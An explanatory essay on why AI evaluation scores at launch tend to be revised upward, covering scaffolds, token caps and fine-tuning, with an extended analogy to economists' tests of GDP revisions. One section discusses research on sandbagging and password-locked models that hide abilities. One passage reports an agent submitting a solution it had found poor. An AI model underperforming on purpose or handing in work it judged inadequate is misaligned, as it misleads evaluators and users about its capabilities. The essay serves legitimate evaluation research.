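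METR then kept the June 2023 weights and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's standard format for calling tools and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the final version, the model generated eight actions at each step, and a second model selected one. METR had trained this second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The final agent completed 38% of the tasks, but the eight-point gain was not statistically significant.

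METR tentatively concluded that evaluators should not test a raw model, and that dramatic improvements are hard to find once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement, because its staff had tried only some of the obvious techniques and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service. However, METR had picked tasks whose difficulty would separate these agents, which probably exaggerated the differences between them.

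Only the eight-point gain from better scaffolds counts as elicitation for an ordinary user, because OpenAI produced the increase from 5% to 30% by changing the model's weights.

The experiment also showed that a scaffold can lower a score. The same model did noticeably worse with two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, than with METR's basic one.

### Larger gains on software and cyber tasks

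Later comparisons found bigger effects. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that an agent must fix. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on it with a simple scaffold, and the model scored about 33%. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%.

The simple scaffold had a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, and it stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The best scaffolds typically use more computing power on each problem and include prompts written for this benchmark, such as instructions for isolating the bug, writing tests and trying again. Some of the 29-point gap therefore comes from the extra computing power, and some of it may not carry over to other kinds of work.

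The public leaderboard has a similar range. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears there with nine scaffolds and that its scores span 29.8 points. However, Anthropic released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, so a comparison by name alone may attribute to scaffolds some of the difference caused by the weights.

There is less evidence on dangerous capabilities. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two weeks of concentrated work on the scaffold for its cyber tests. Staff rewrote prompts, improved the command-line tool and changed the agent's design to suit longer tasks. The new scaffold raised one leading model's score by nearly ten percentage points at the same token limit. It also needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised scaffold to reach a 25% success rate. The report does not make clear whether the measured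 tasks were separate from those used for tuning, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

### Three results from 2026

By 2026, many software engineers were using commercial scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that much of the real-world improvement in AI during 2025 came from these products rather than from better models, and criticised METR for not testing them. A commenter pointed out that METR had tested them.

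In its most detailed comparison, published in February 2026, METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. It also tested GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model suggest several actions and rate them before the agent takes one.

To compare the resulting time horizons, METR repeatedly resampled its data and counted how often each scaffold had the longer one. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

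The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR thought small changes, such as prompts telling the agent not to give up early, might help moderately. METR's result is therefore compatible with engineers getting much more out of Claude Code when they supervise it.

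*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace tested five models on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each. The three scaffolds were ReAct, one in which the model wrote a plan and then carried it out, and one in which the model took separate roles as planner, actor and rater.

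The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models broke many attempts, mostly in the two more structured scaffolds, so the gap for those models depends on whether the broken attempts count as failures.

| Model | Level 1, broken attempts excluded | Level 2, broken attempts excluded | Level 2, broken attempts counted as failures |
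|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Anthropic's models fit that prediction on the easier questions, where the gap between the two scaffolds falls from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest, to 3 for Opus, the strongest. But on the harder questions, Opus has the largest gap, scoring 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% with ReAct.

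The 28-point gap probably doesn't come only from how the scaffolds organise the work. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Excluding the broken attempts is reasonable, but it would inflate the structured scaffolds' scores if those attempts involved unusually hard questions. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, and a separate planning step may help more when a model can't reason at length before acting.

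Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied both cost and accuracy using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agents' scores and costs that covered 18 models. For most benchmarks, they could compare a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price.

The benchmark and the price together accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the scaffold to the regression improved the fit more than adding the model did. This comparison may favour scaffolds, because most of them appear on only one benchmark. The regression can therefore fit each of those scaffolds to a single set of tasks, while it has to give each model one effect across every benchmark.

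On GAIA, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others. Any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same relative ranking.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement arises because METR measured time horizons while Starace measured percentage points. Suppose again that a model's 50% time horizon is five times its 80% horizon and that success falls along a logistic curve. A scaffold that raises success from 50% to 60% on tasks of a given length would then make the 50% horizon about 1.6 times as long. Raising success from 50% to 78% would make it more than four times as long. METR's test could easily have missed the smaller effect but would have been more likely to detect the larger one.

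*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. One was deliberately bare and never retried a failed tool call or checked its own work. The best scaffold scored 8.5 to 13 points higher than the bare one, while changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model when the models are about equally good. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because they chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard. They also found that changing the scaffold reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one attempt in 200.

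Mature scaffolds differ much less from each other. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three established open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rates differed by at most eight percentage points across scaffolds, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

The general scaffold that Gundlach and colleagues used as their baseline was weak on some tasks. In figures that Zhang and colleagues cite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified with that scaffold and 68% with one designed for software repair. METR's default scaffolds already worked well on the tasks in its test, so Claude Code and Codex could improve less on them.

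Differences in cost explain another part of the disagreement. In the tests by Vats and Golev, one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, although their success rates were similar. Some of that difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Even so, the choice of scaffold would have a large effect in a study that measured price, but very little in one that measured accuracy with a generous token budget. A low token cap can make the scores differ too, because the scaffold that uses more tokens reaches the cap first.

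The effect also depends on the kind of task. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared a minimal scaffold with OpenCode, a full coding product, using ten models from two Chinese families. On SWE-bench Pro, where agents mostly make small repairs to existing software, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. For the strongest DeepSeek model, it was 0.6 points.

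The pattern reversed when agents had to write an entire program from scratch. Only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode, gaining seven to nine points. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on small repairs, so they no longer need the scaffold's help with them. An open-ended task requires more organisation, but a weak model can't make use of the extra tools.

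The same pattern could explain why Opus gained so much from structure on Starace's harder questions and almost nothing on the easier ones. It doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 gained little on either.

Which scaffold works better also depends on the model. In preliminary measurements, METR found that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. An evaluator who tested both models only in Triframe would have underestimated Opus 4.5 relative to GPT-5.

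*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) suggests how a scaffold can have this effect, using a benchmark in which agents must get published research code to run. Agents that found the cause of a problem and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. In OpenAI's Codex, agents used direct fixes 82% of the time, compared with 49% in a scaffold made for the benchmark. Rewriting may be more common on harder problems, so the choice of strategy probably accounts for only part of the difference in success.

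Finally, the effort put into a scaffold matters more than its complexity. Hu and colleagues added one component at a time to the minimal scaffold. Task-specific helpers raised the score by 4 to 6 points, while general-purpose helpers lowered it. Compressing the record of earlier work cut token use by more than half but lowered the score by 4 to 5 points, probably because it removed details that the agent needed later. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) likewise finds that a simple scaffold with well-chosen tools can do nearly as well as a much more elaborate one.

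These findings make it risky to apply METR's result to dangerous capabilities. Developers have worked for years on software engineering agents, and METR's own tests had given it a good baseline. Pimpale and colleagues noted that far less effort had gone into maximizing results on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. AISI then raised scores on its cyber tasks by nearly ten points with two weeks of tuning. The less work others have done on a capability, the more a later team may be able to raise its launch score.

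### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that no prompt or scaffold brings out. How well it works is hard to measure because nobody knows the full ability of an ordinary model.

Researchers get around this problem by training a model to hide an ability that they know it has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password. Suppose such a model scores 70% with the password and 30% without it. If a method raises the score to 60% without the password, it has recovered three quarters of the hidden ability:

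$$\frac{60 - 30}{70 - 30} = 0.75$$

In that study, fine-tuning on a small number of good examples was often enough to recover the hidden ability, even when the examples came from a narrower subject than the test. When researchers had no good examples but could judge the model's answers, they could often recover it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers, though this was somewhat less reliable.

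*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared fine-tuning with methods that need less computation. Some of the models tested had an ordinary password lock, while others used an adapted form of a technique called circuit-breaking, which makes the hidden ability harder to recover. The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and on programming problems.

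On the multiple-choice questions, prompting could recover the hidden ability of both kinds of model, and combining methods helped. Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs, did not work. Ability was much harder to recover on the programming problems, where only fine-tuning and a related kind of training against refusals worked for the circuit-broken models. An evaluator who relied on prompts would have estimated ability roughly correctly on the multiple-choice questions but badly underestimated the same kind of model at programming.

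The study shows that failing to elicit an ability through prompts is weak evidence that the model lacks it, especially on open-ended tasks. It doesn't show how much fine-tuning would add to a typical launch score, because researchers hid these abilities on purpose and an ordinary model may have nothing hidden to recover. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also warns that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform for other reasons.

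Fine-tuning an ordinary model may teach it a new skill as well as reveal one it already had. The difference matters little for a forecast of eventual capability, since the user ends up with the capability either way. But the evaluator has to keep the test tasks out of the training examples, or the score will rise because the model has learned the answers.

The gain also depends on who is using the model. Customers can fine-tune a closed model only if the developer offers that service, and only within its limits, while anyone with the weights can train the model as they like, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. A launch estimate based on prompts and scaffolds may therefore be adequate for ordinary customers but much too low for a group that has stolen the weights.

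### Differences on one date and improvement over time

A comparison of today's scaffolds is different from a measurement of how much scaffolds will improve. Let $y_0$ be the launch estimate, and let $b_0$ be the score that the best scaffold available at launch would give the same weights. Let $b_h$ be the best available score $h$ months later, with the same tasks and token budget. If the later test uses the best scaffold, the gain from better scaffolds is

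$$b_h - y_0 = (b_0 - y_0) + (b_h - b_0)$$

Part of the revision comes from methods the launch team missed, and the rest comes from methods people invented afterwards. Suppose a launch team reports 40%, an existing scaffold would have given 50%, and a scaffold written the following year gives 55%. The total revision is 15 points, and the team could have found 10 of them at launch by trying more scaffolds. The team would need to allow for luck, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high.

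Almost all the evidence on scaffolds concerns the first term. Gundlach and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether scaffolds have improved over time or how much they could still improve.

METR's GPT-4 experiment comes closest to measuring the second term. METR tested four scaffolds on the same weights, roughly following its progress over a year. Success rose from 30% to 38%, which could be due to chance. This is one team's progress with one model, and other teams may have improved faster.

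*Coding Agents Have Converged* found five cases in which someone submitted the same scaffold and model to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard more than once, on different dates. The scores within each case differed by 2.6 to 23.2 percentage points, with a median of 5.4. The paper treats these differences as a measure of how poorly results replicate, so they aren't evidence of progress.

UK AISI has tracked the gap in success rates between the best scaffold and a minimal one on SWE-bench. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the best scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and has since narrowed. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the benchmark has become too easy, or scaffold developers haven't caught up with the newest models. The comparison also switches to a new model whenever a stronger one appears, so it doesn't measure how much any single model's score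 rose after launch.

The rate of improvement may also be changing, because AI can now do some of the work of improving scaffolds. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that starts with only a command line and rewrites its own scaffold after studying its results. New tools and a long-term memory improved its performance, but the new prompt alone reduced it. Zhang and colleagues report that the same method raised GPT-5.4's score on a set of command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. If such systems become common, METR's figure of eight points in a year may be a poor guide to the next few years.

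An evaluator could measure the second term directly by testing the same weights every few months with the best public scaffold then available, while keeping the tasks and token budget fixed. Models with public weights are the easiest to use because no developer can withdraw or update them partway through.

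## How economists test whether revisions can be predicted

If evaluators retested the same weights every few months, they would have a series of revisions. Some might follow a pattern already visible at launch, while others would be surprises. Economists separate the two by comparing each revision with what people knew when the first estimate came out.

### Noise and news

Write $p_t$ for the first estimate of growth in quarter $t$ and $f_t$ for the final figure. The revision is

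$$r_t = f_t - p_t$$

Suppose a statistical agency surveys a small sample of shops and publishes whatever total the sample gives. By luck, the sample will sometimes include too many busy shops. The first estimate is then the final figure plus an error:

$$p_t = f_t + u_t$$

The error $u_t$ is noise, unrelated to the final figure. A larger survey later removes it, so the revision is $-u_t$. High first estimates are more likely to contain a positive error, so they tend to come down, and low ones tend to go up. The errors also make first estimates more variable than final figures:

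$$\text{Var}(p_t) = \text{Var}(f_t) + \text{Var}(u_t)$$

Now suppose the agency publishes its best forecast of the final figure, using everything it knows. Then

$$f_t = p_t + e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is news, so it is unrelated to the first estimate. It is related to the final figure, however, because quarters with pleasant surprises end up with higher growth. The variance now rises from the first estimate to the last:

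$$\text{Var}(f_t) = \text{Var}(p_t) + \text{Var}(e_t)$$

This happens because a good forecast varies less than the thing it predicts. The best forecast of a die roll is the average, 3.5, every time, although the rolls range from 1 to 6.

Croushore (2008), in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, gives an example in which one agency could produce either kind of estimate. Its sample suggests output grew by 1.2%. Employment grew by 1.5% and productivity has recently been growing by 1.0%, which together suggest output growth of 2.5%. National income, another guide to output, grew by 0.8%. If the agency publishes its sample result of 1.2%, later revisions will remove noise. If past data show that 1.2%, 2.5% and 0.8% deserve equal weight, the best forecast is their average, 1.5%, and revisions to that figure will be news.

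An AI evaluator who reports a measured score is like the agency that publishes 1.2%. The evaluator may know that the token cap was low and that nobody had tuned the scaffold, but the score isn't adjusted for either. Later revisions could therefore be predictable even if the evaluator measured everything correctly.

### The test regression

The usual test is a regression that economists call Mincer–Zarnowitz, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1969:

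$$r_t = \alpha + \beta p_t + \gamma z_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $z_t$ is any other information available when the first estimate came out, such as an interest rate, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the revision that the regression doesn't account for. If revisions are pure news, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are all zero. Economists check whether the estimated values are further from zero than chance would explain.

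If only the constant $\alpha$ differs from zero, first estimates are wrong by the same amount on average. A constant of 0.5 would mean that they are typically half a point too low, whatever their level. When the slope $\beta$ also differs from zero, the constant is harder to interpret. It is then the predicted revision for a quarter in which the first estimate showed no growth. The average revision, leaving out the other information, is

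$$\bar r = \alpha + \beta \bar p$$

where $\bar p$ is the average first estimate.

A negative slope means that unusually high first estimates tend to fall relative to low ones, as they would under noise. In the pure noise case,

$$\beta = -\frac{\text{Var}(u_t)}{\text{Var}(f_t) + \text{Var}(u_t)}$$

so a slope of −0.4 means that error makes up 40% of the variance of the first estimates. A positive slope means that the agency has been too cautious, and that users should move its first estimates further from the average.

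Once someone has estimated the constant and slope, correcting a new first estimate is easy. Leaving out the other information, the corrected figure is

$$p_t + \alpha + \beta p_t = \alpha + (1 + \beta)\,p_t$$

A researcher could run the same test on AI evaluations by using models in place of quarters. The revision would be $y_h - y_0$, with the same number of months $h$ for every model, and $z$ could include the token budget at launch. This application is untested. A positive average revision would mean that launch scores tend to be too low and that users could adjust for this.

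A negative slope would be weaker evidence of noise in launch scores than in estimates of economic growth. A model that scores 95% at launch can gain at most five points, while one that scores 20% can gain up to 80. High scores would therefore tend to rise less than low ones even if launch scores had no random error.

### What Mankiw and Shapiro found

Mankiw and Shapiro based their main tests on the 28 quarters from 1976 to 1982. Revisions to annualized real growth (growth after removing inflation), from the estimate made 15 days after the quarter to the final figure, had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. This is large for an economy that grew by about 2.4% a year over the period. When the early estimate showed no growth, there was still an 18% chance that the final figure would be above 2%.

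The spread of the estimates fits the news model closely. The early estimates of real growth had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. If the revisions were pure news, the final figures should have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{4.0^2 + 2.2^2} \approx 4.6$$

which is what Mankiw and Shapiro observed. If the revisions had only removed noise, the final figures would have varied less than the early ones, with a standard deviation of about 3.3.

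The regression result was the same. For the total revision to real growth, the slope on the early estimate was −0.01 and the constant was 0.40, and neither was statistically significant. Mankiw and Shapiro also tried the previous quarter's growth, the season, the Treasury bill rate and the stock market return, but none helped predict the total revision.

The one exception was the revision between 45 and 75 days after the quarter, which was positive on average and partly predictable. Its standard deviation for real growth was only 0.5 points, and Mankiw and Shapiro thought the result might be a statistical accident.

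They contrasted these figures with early estimates of the money supply, which behaved much more like noisy measurements. They suggested that the two agencies' methods explained the difference. BEA staff met to review the output figures and adjusted them by judgement before release. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, controls the money supply as well as measuring it, so it may have been reluctant to adjust its estimates in the same way.

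Mankiw and Shapiro warned against making too much of their results, because so small a sample makes predictable revisions hard to detect. The average revision to real growth was 0.4 points. With a standard deviation of 2.2 points and 28 quarters, its standard error is also about 0.4 points:

$$\frac{2.2}{\sqrt{28}} \approx 0.42$$

A true bias of that size would therefore usually go undetected. In their defence, Mankiw and Shapiro noted that they had found some predictable revisions in the pre-1976 figures, which they distrusted, even though they had no more observations for that period.

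The problem would be worse for AI evaluations. If a researcher had revisions for twelve models, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average revision would have to exceed about 6 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The true threshold may be higher, because one new scaffold can raise the scores of several models at once, so their revisions are not independent. With so few models, a finding that revisions "are not predictable" would mean little unless the researcher also reported how large a bias the test could have missed.

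### Seven countries, seven answers

Faust, Rogers and Wright (2000), in *News and Noise in G-7 GDP Announcements*, ran the regression for each G7 country. They compared the first growth figure the OECD published for each quarter with the figure in its April 1999 data. Their samples end in 1997 and start in 1965 for the United States, Britain and Canada, and in late 1987 for France.

The growth rates in the table are quarterly, so multiplying the average revisions by about four makes them comparable with Mankiw and Shapiro's annual rates. The fourth column gives the share of the variation in revisions that the regression explains using only a constant and the first estimate.

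| Country | Average revision (points) | Slope | Variation accounted for | Change in squared error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.10 | −0.10 | 2% | +7% |
| France | 0.01 | −0.24 | 7% | not tested |
| Canada | 0.18 | −0.39 | 27% | −27% |
| Germany | 0.11 | −0.48 | 40% | −37% |
| Japan | −0.07 | −0.41 | 42% | −35% |
| Britain | 0.30 | −0.52 | 52% | −52% |
| Italy | 0.11 | −0.64 | 62% | −31% |

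American revisions were almost unpredictable, as Mankiw and Shapiro had found, but Italian, British and Japanese ones were highly predictable. In those three countries, first estimates also varied at least 1.3 times as much as final figures, which is another sign of noise. The German results are less reliable because the first and final figures come from different databases.

Japan shows why the constant and the average revision can differ. Its constant was 0.33, which was statistically significant, although its average revision was slightly negative. First estimates of Japanese growth averaged 0.98%, and at that level the negative slope more than cancelled the constant:

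$$0.33 - 0.41 \times 0.98 \approx -0.07$$

The British figures include the most dramatic revision that Faust and colleagues mention. The first estimate for early 1971 showed output shrinking by 4.7% in one quarter, while the final figure showed a fall of 1.2%. The British constant of 0.44 and slope of −0.52 would have corrected the first estimate to

$$0.44 + (1 - 0.52) \times (-4.7) \approx -1.8$$

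This is much closer to the final figure. But nobody could have made this exact correction in 1971, because Faust and colleagues estimated the constant and slope from data up to 1997.

They dealt with this problem by repeating the exercise as if in real time. Starting with the twentieth quarter for each country, they estimated the regression using only earlier quarters, used it to correct the next quarter's first estimate, and moved forward one quarter at a time. The correction cut the average squared error by about half for Britain and a third for Japan (last column of the table), and both improvements were statistically significant. The improvements for Canada, Germany and Italy could have been due to chance.

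For the United States, the correction slightly raised the error. The regression had found a weak pattern in past revisions, and estimating it badly added more error than using it removed. The same could easily happen to someone who corrects AI launch scores using a handful of past models. The real-time test also assumes that final figures arrive after a year, but some revisions take much longer, so the test probably makes the corrections look a little easier than they were.

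Publication speed doesn't seem to be the main reason the countries differed so much. In the late 1990s, Britain published its first figure 26 days after the quarter ended and the United States after 30, yet only the British revisions were highly predictable. A better explanation may be how each agency combined its data. An agency can measure output from production, spending or income, and Britain relied mainly on production data for its first figure. Even if all three measures are unbiased and equally noisy, publishing one of them without adjustment leads to predictable revisions. To prevent this, the agency would have to move the first figure towards the average, and move it further the noisier the measure is.

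Faust and colleagues also tested whether share prices, interest rates, oil prices, the season and national elections could predict revisions. In Japan, the last growth figure before an election was later revised down by about 0.3 points more than other figures, or more than a full point at an annual rate. Businesses may delay investment until they know who has won, and the agency's usual methods may miss the delay, so the pattern need not mean political manipulation. Outside France, these variables added little to what could already be predicted from the first estimate.

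### A real pattern can still be of little use

Dynan and Elmendorf (2001), in *Do Provisional Estimates of Output Miss Economic Turning Points?*, used a longer American record, from 1968 to 2000. First estimates of growth averaged 2.6% a year, and the latest figures averaged 3.3%. With this many quarters, the average upward revision of about two-thirds of a percentage point was statistically significant.

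Some of that bias would have been impossible to predict. Dynan and Elmendorf calculate that benchmark revisions, which can change the definition of output, added 0.3 points to average growth. In 1999, for example, the BEA began to count businesses' software purchases as investment, a decision that a forecaster in 1970 could not have known about. Croushore notes that a bias visible afterwards may come from new definitions, and lists only four papers that had clearly predicted revisions in real time.

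Dynan and Elmendorf also show how easy it is to mistake a pattern seen in hindsight for a forecast. In November 1990, Federal Reserve officials had estimates of annual growth rates of 1.7%, 0.4% and 1.8% for the first three quarters of the year. Those rates were later revised to 5.1%, 0.9% and −0.7%, and the United States had been in recession since the summer. Across the whole sample, when growth sped up by one point according to the latest data, the first estimate was about a quarter of a point too low, and when growth slowed by one point, it was too high by about the same amount.

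No one could have used this rule at the time, because knowing whether growth had sped up or slowed down requires the latest data. The pattern is also compatible with the news hypothesis, under which the revision always correlates with the final figure. Evaluators could make the same mistake by trying to forecast revisions from the observation that launch scores were furthest too low for the AI models that later proved most capable. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone identify those models at launch.

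Dynan and Elmendorf therefore ran a separate test using only information available at the time. For the whole period, adding the first estimate, financial data and consumer confidence barely improved predictions. From 1984 onwards, many of the same variables were statistically significant. Later revisions tended to remove about half of any gap between a first estimate and the average, and high consumer confidence predicted an upward revision.

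Yet all this information reduced the standard error of the prediction by only about 5% compared with a regression that already accounted for the average revision and the season. If a range of plus or minus 2.0 points had an 80% chance of containing the final figure, the extra information would narrow it to about plus or minus 1.9. The variables helped predict revisions, but most of each revision remained unpredicted.

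Correcting the average bias would have helped by a similarly small amount. Over the full period, revisions had an average of about 0.67 points and a standard deviation of 2.13. Removing the bias would have reduced the typical error from

$$\sqrt{2.13^2 + 0.67^2} \approx 2.2$$

to about 2.1. The gain is small because the bias is small compared with the scatter. If AI launch scores later rose by 15 points on average with a standard deviation of 10, both invented numbers, the same correction would reduce the typical error from 18 points to 10. The size of the bias relative to the scatter matters more for a forecaster than whether the bias is statistically significant.

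The same kind of information reduced the standard error by more than 5% for some parts of the economy, including about 20% for consumer spending and, in the later period, more than 40% for imports. Mankiw and Shapiro had already suggested that errors in the parts of national output may cancel when the agency adds them up. Errors cancel only if some are too high and others too low. A low token cap can only reduce the score on the tasks it affects, so averaging over more tasks would not remove that error.

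### Whether the biases have lasted

*Data Revisions are not Well-Behaved* (Aruoba, 2008) examined revisions to a wide range of major American economic variables. The revisions did not average zero, so the first announcements were biased. The revisions were also large compared with the variables themselves, and predictable from information available at the time. Mankiw and Shapiro's result for total output therefore doesn't extend to American economic data in general. Aruoba's paper is one of the four on Croushore's list of successful real-time predictions.

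For total US output, most of the average bias has since disappeared. BEA (2023) compares first estimates for 1996 to 2022 with the latest figures and finds an average revision of 0.1 points at an annual rate, too small to distinguish from zero. Individual revisions were still large, averaging 1.3 points ignoring direction. Adding Dynan and Elmendorf's two-thirds of a point to each first estimate after 1996 would have made the estimates less accurate on average.

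Revisions to some other data have stayed predictable for longer. *Are Revisions to State-Level GDP Data in the US Well Behaved?*, a 2025 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that first estimates of state output are not efficient forecasts of the later figures in any state except Georgia. Revisions to the state figures tend to be biased, large or predictable. A good record for the national total therefore doesn't guarantee a good record for the states, even though the same agency produces both.

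Glass (2018), in *Predictability of Euro Area Revisions*, finds biased and predictable revisions in the countries that use the euro. When Glass treated the latest available data as final, a simple test showed no clear bias in some series, including consumer spending. Bias appeared after Glass allowed for dates when the pattern of revisions changed. Glass could look for these changes in the complete record, but a forecaster needs to notice one soon after it happens.

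Faust and colleagues had similarly warned that an old pattern may not continue, because agencies keep changing their methods. They repeated their tests using only the last ten years of data. Revisions were still predictable in Germany, Italy and Japan, with weaker evidence for Britain, but the pattern in Canada had disappeared. Using only recent data helps when methods are changing, but it leaves fewer observations and less time for the final figures to settle. Anyone forecasting revisions to AI evaluations would face the same trade-off, probably more severely, because scaffolds and token budgets have changed so much within a few years.

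### Removing a predictable revision at the source

An agency that learns its revisions are predictable can change how it makes the first estimate. The Federal Reserve did this with its index of industrial production, which measures the output of factories, mines and utilities. According to Croushore, who cites Kennedy's *An analysis of revisions to the industrial production index* (1990), it found that revisions were predictable and changed its procedures, after which the predictability disappeared.

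Later evidence suggests the improvement was less complete. Swanson and van Dijk (2003), in *Are Statistical Reporting Agencies Getting It Right?*, studied every monthly release of the index for 1963 to 2001, excluding the large revisions that come with new definitions and base years. Before seasonal adjustment, the average revision to annualized monthly growth fell from 2.1 percentage points before mid-1976 to 0.5 afterwards. Most of this improvement came too early for Kennedy's paper to have caused it.

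The unadjusted figures had no detectable bias after about three months of revisions. The seasonally adjusted figures, which remove regular effects such as holidays, stayed biased for about a year. Swanson and van Dijk think the adjustment may be responsible. Statisticians estimate how much of a change in March is seasonal using data from the months before and after it, and the later months are missing at first. Swanson and van Dijk's sample includes years before and after the Federal Reserve changed its procedures, so their result doesn't directly contradict Croushore. But it casts doubt on whether that one change removed every predictable revision.

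AI evaluators could often make the same kind of repair. If a low token cap explained most of their past revisions, they could raise the cap for the next model instead of adding a correction to its score. Unlike a statistical correction, a higher cap would also show which additional tasks the model can complete. But the old regression would no longer apply, and anyone who kept using it would correct for the low cap twice and overestimate what the model can do.

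## Why evaluation revisions lean upward, and when they do not

Raising the token cap removes one predictable cause of upward revisions. Others remain, because people keep looking for better ways to use a model after its release.

Suppose the weights, tasks, scoring rules and token budget all stay fixed. A method is a particular combination of prompts, tools and scaffold, and method $m$ has a true success rate $\theta_m$ on those tasks. Let $M_0$ be the set of methods that someone has tried by launch, and $M_h$ the set that someone has tried $h$ months later. The later set includes all the earlier methods, so

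$$\max_{m \in M_h} \theta_m \;\ge\; \max_{m \in M_0} \theta_m$$

A new method can raise the best score but can't lower it, because users can go back to the old method if the new one does worse. So the expected revision is positive as long as there is some chance of finding a better method.

Missing a good method can only make a launch score too low, so this error doesn't fit either of the economists' models, pure news or pure noise, in which revisions would average zero. Launch scores also contain luck, which can make them too high or too low.

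The argument concerns the best method anyone has tried, which may not be the one an evaluator picks. Evaluators see only measured scores, and the method they pick may have scored highest by luck.

### The best of three methods and the best of thirty

The size of the expected revision depends on how much methods differ and how many the launch team tried. No published study appears to have measured this for dangerous capabilities, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

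Suppose the true scores of different methods follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best of three draws from a bell curve lies 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 lies 2.04 above it:

$$5 \times 0.85 \approx 4.2 \qquad 5 \times 2.04 \approx 10.2$$

If a team tried three methods at launch, the best would be about 4 points better than the average method. Once people had tried 30 methods, the best would be about 10 points better than average. The expected revision is therefore about 6 points, which the team could have predicted at launch.

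| Methods tried | Expected best score, in points above the average method |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 12.5 |

The gains from trying more methods shrink quickly. Going from 3 methods to 30 adds 6 points, but going from 30 to 100 adds only 2.3. A forecaster would therefore want to know how many methods the launch team tried.

A standard deviation of 5 points is plausible for mature scaffolds. The three coding scaffolds that Vats and Golev compared differed by at most 8 points, which suggests a standard deviation of no more than about 5, including variation due to luck. The 29.8-point spread among Claude 3.5 Sonnet's nine leaderboard scaffolds suggests about 10, although differences between the scaffolds may not explain all of it. With a standard deviation of 10, the expected revision would double to 12 points.

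Real methods aren't independent draws from a bell curve. Engineers build on what worked before, so later methods tend to be better than earlier ones, and the calculation may underestimate the revision. But many scaffolds are close copies of each other, so 30 of them may be equivalent to only ten independent tries. The calculation also fails for a model that already scores close to 100%.

### How luck can produce the same rise

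Now suppose that all 30 methods are equally good and succeed half the time. An evaluator tests each with 100 independent attempts. The standard error of each measured score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. The measured scores therefore vary as much as the true scores did in the previous example, although the methods don't differ at all. The best of three would score about 54% on average, and the best of 30 about 60%. The published score would rise by the same 6 points without anyone having found a better way to use the model.

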